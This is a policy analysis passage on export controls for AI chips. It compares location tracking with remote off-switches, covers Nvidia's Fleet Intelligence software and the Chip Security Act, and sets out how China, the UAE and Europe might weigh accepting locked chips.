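A location check works like the fail-open lock with an alarm that armed forces might accept. A smuggled chip keeps running, but the seller learns that it has moved or stopped responding, and can then refuse further sales to that customer or alert prosecutors. An off-switch would go further by giving someone else power over the buyer's work. Buyers may still fear that location checks will lead to off-switches, because a chip that regularly proves its location would need only one more firmware rule to shut down when a check fails.

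The American chip industry first opposed the requirement on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But Nvidia's product makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for the company's newest chips.

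### Nvidia's tracking software

That product is Fleet Intelligence, free software that Nvidia introduced in 2025. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern", and how many. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, as reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

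The software covers more than 100,000 chips. This is weak evidence that customers accept tracking, because Nvidia sells millions of data-center chips a year and also markets the software as a way to monitor equipment health. The new requirement will be a better test, but Nvidia has not said when it starts or what will happen to companies that refuse.

### The case against a built-in off-switch

Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence mentions no way to disable a chip. In August 2025, the company had argued publicly against off-switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that building them into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure. Its chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attack or failure could do damage far beyond AI companies. Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls,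 but compared a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

The point about a single failure is the strongest, because the theft or loss of a licence issuer's signing keys could affect every chip that relied on them. Dividing the keys between batches of chips or between states would reduce this danger but not remove it.

Nvidia's historical example is less convincing. In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which officials would hold spare keys. Nvidia presents its failure as proof that built-in access endangers users. But the best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. A similar flaw in an AI chip's lock would let the owner evade the off-switch, not expose the owner to attack. Clipper is better evidence that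 buyers distrust such devices, since few people wanted one.

Much of Nvidia's argument also concerns secret controls that work without the user's consent. An offline licence could be public, and a buyer could agree to it in the sales contract. Nvidia's remaining objections would be that nobody can make the lock secure and that customers would no longer buy the chip. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the second.

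The Chip Security Act doesn't require an off-switch, so its supporters mostly defend tracking instead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese buyers have repeatedly obtained American chips illegally and that tracking would make export controls more effective. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000, so that sum would buy about 80,000 chips, or fewer if it included servers. Tracking could help investigators find such a shipment, but by then the new owner might have been using the chips for months.

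### China: suspicion and a partial substitute

Nvidia published its case against off-switches in English and Chinese. The week before, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives to ask about possible "tracking and positioning" in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported the company's denial, written by its chief security officer.

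No public evidence shows that the H20 contained such a device. But when American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act two months before the summons, they said the technology for it already existed. A Chinese official who believed them had good reason to ask whether Nvidia was already using it. The question may also have suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The suspicion about the H20 was as hard to disprove as Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American nuclear locks.

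Like France around 1960, China has an inferior substitute that is improving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A job that took the larger site a month would take this one about 14 months. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

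In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Huawei's chips can therefore run a finished model for the public. They may not yet be able to replace Nvidia's for training the next one, but de Gaulle did not wait for an equal substitute either.

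Chinese companies have been less cautious than their government's suspicions suggest. Faisal reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Other Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, whose owners can cut them off at any time. A company may accept this risk for work it can move elsewhere, even if its government won't accept it for the whole country.

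The United States has not asked China to accept a disclosed lock. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 chip there in return for a 25 percent fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The rule that followed in January also required the Chinese buyer to screen its customers and the chips to undergo independent testing in the United States. The testing was meant to verify performance and security, but a suspicious buyer could see it as another chance for someone to tamper with the chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, but this is not evidence that China refused a lock, because Washington never offered those chips with one.

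### The United Arab Emirates: chips without a lock

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is closer to West Germany's position. It makes no advanced AI chips, and Huawei could hardly supply enough to replace Nvidia's. It also has a military partnership with the United States.

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the UAE's government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual export licences. It also made the country eligible for licence-free purchases of some military goods and satellites. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The bureau cited the UAE's support for American military operations and its commitment to preventing diversion.

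The bureau's announcement does not mention a chip lock. Washington used the UAE's dependence to obtain money and political support. It will now find it harder to use the same chips as an inducement, unless it threatens to withdraw the privilege. Congress could still impose location checks, because the 2025 text of the Chip Security Act covers exports to any "foreign country", including partners.

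### Europe: more data centers, mostly American chips

European governments want more computing capacity under their own control. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). EUbusiness reported that month that the EU's envoy for industrial AI had proposed, in a blueprint, raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030.

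Most of the processors in these centers would probably come from Nvidia, so Europe would still depend on American chips. Half of the €30 billion would buy roughly half a million chips at the price of an H100. Europe would own the buildings and set the rules for using them, but a lock in the chips would give their supplier or its government a veto over their use. The German worry about a "kill switch" in the F-35 suggests that voters would notice such a veto.

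Europe also has leverage that West Germany lacked in the 1960s, since ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that Nvidia's manufacturers cannot do without. In Congress, the MATCH Act, one of the two bills that accompany the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators have softened it, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. A European government could ask for a similar concession on chips, though cutting off the machines would also hurt European chip buyers.

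| | China | UAE | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on American chips | High for training leading models | Very high | Very high |
| Substitute | Huawei chips, in smaller numbers | None of its own | None at scale, but it supplies essential machines |
| Benefit offered | Some H200 sales | Licence-free chips and easier military trade | Nvidia promises allied customers "first and best access" |
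| Main American conditions so far | A fee, testing and customer screening | Investment and preventing diversion | Location software for neoclouds |

The table covers what American officials and Nvidia have asked for, which is much less than a lock. So it doesn't show that the UAE or Europe would accept an off-switch, or that China would refuse one under all conditions.

### What a seller could offer in return

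The simplest inducement to accept locks is more or better chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) suggested that security mechanisms could lead to more flexible export rules and larger shipments for partners. Supporters say tracking would let companies sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fearing the chips would end up in China.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, asked Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian office, whether it would adopt Nvidia's software. He said that if promising to use it helped to get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also worried that the rules could slow sales to honest customers and risk "vilifying an entire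 region". His answer shows that a reseller will trade location data for access, but a government has more to lose if it lets a foreign state stop its chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a locked American chip does 3 units of useful work a year. If the seller stops it, the buyer gets no work from it and loses another 10 units to the disruption. The buyer should accept the chip only if a stop is unlikely enough that the chip's expected value exceeds that of the best unlocked alternative.

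| Value of the unlocked alternative | Highest acceptable chance of a stop | If the locked chip does 5 units of work | If a stop causes 5 units of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 33% | 38% |
| 1 | 15% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | 13% |

A buyer with a good substitute will therefore tolerate much less risk, even if the American chip is clearly better. Halving the disruption can help about as much as offering a far better chip, at least for a buyer with a poor substitute. A seller could reduce the disruption by slowing chips down instead of stopping them, or by always leaving enough running for essential services.

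Giving buyers a say in the rules could make it less likely that their chips are stopped. West Germany and Italy settled for consultation on nuclear plans, but a chip buyer would get more protection from a signing key or a guarantee that its chips could always do certain work. Washington has offered neither, and its policy has changed often enough to make buyers cautious, since even those that trust the present administration can't be sure what the next rule will be. In 2026 alone, it opened H200 sales to China, gave the UAE licence-free access and imposed the new licence requirement on five countries. One of the bills in the defense package would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

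The United States could also put the same lock on its own chips, as Kennedy did with American nuclear weapons in Europe. Currently, though, the Chip Security Act covers exports, and Nvidia's requirement covers only foreign neoclouds. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Sharing the lock would make the restriction less insulting and give American companies a reason to insist that it work reliably. But the arrangement would still be unequal if Washington alone issued the licences, because American owners could count on their government to renew theirs.
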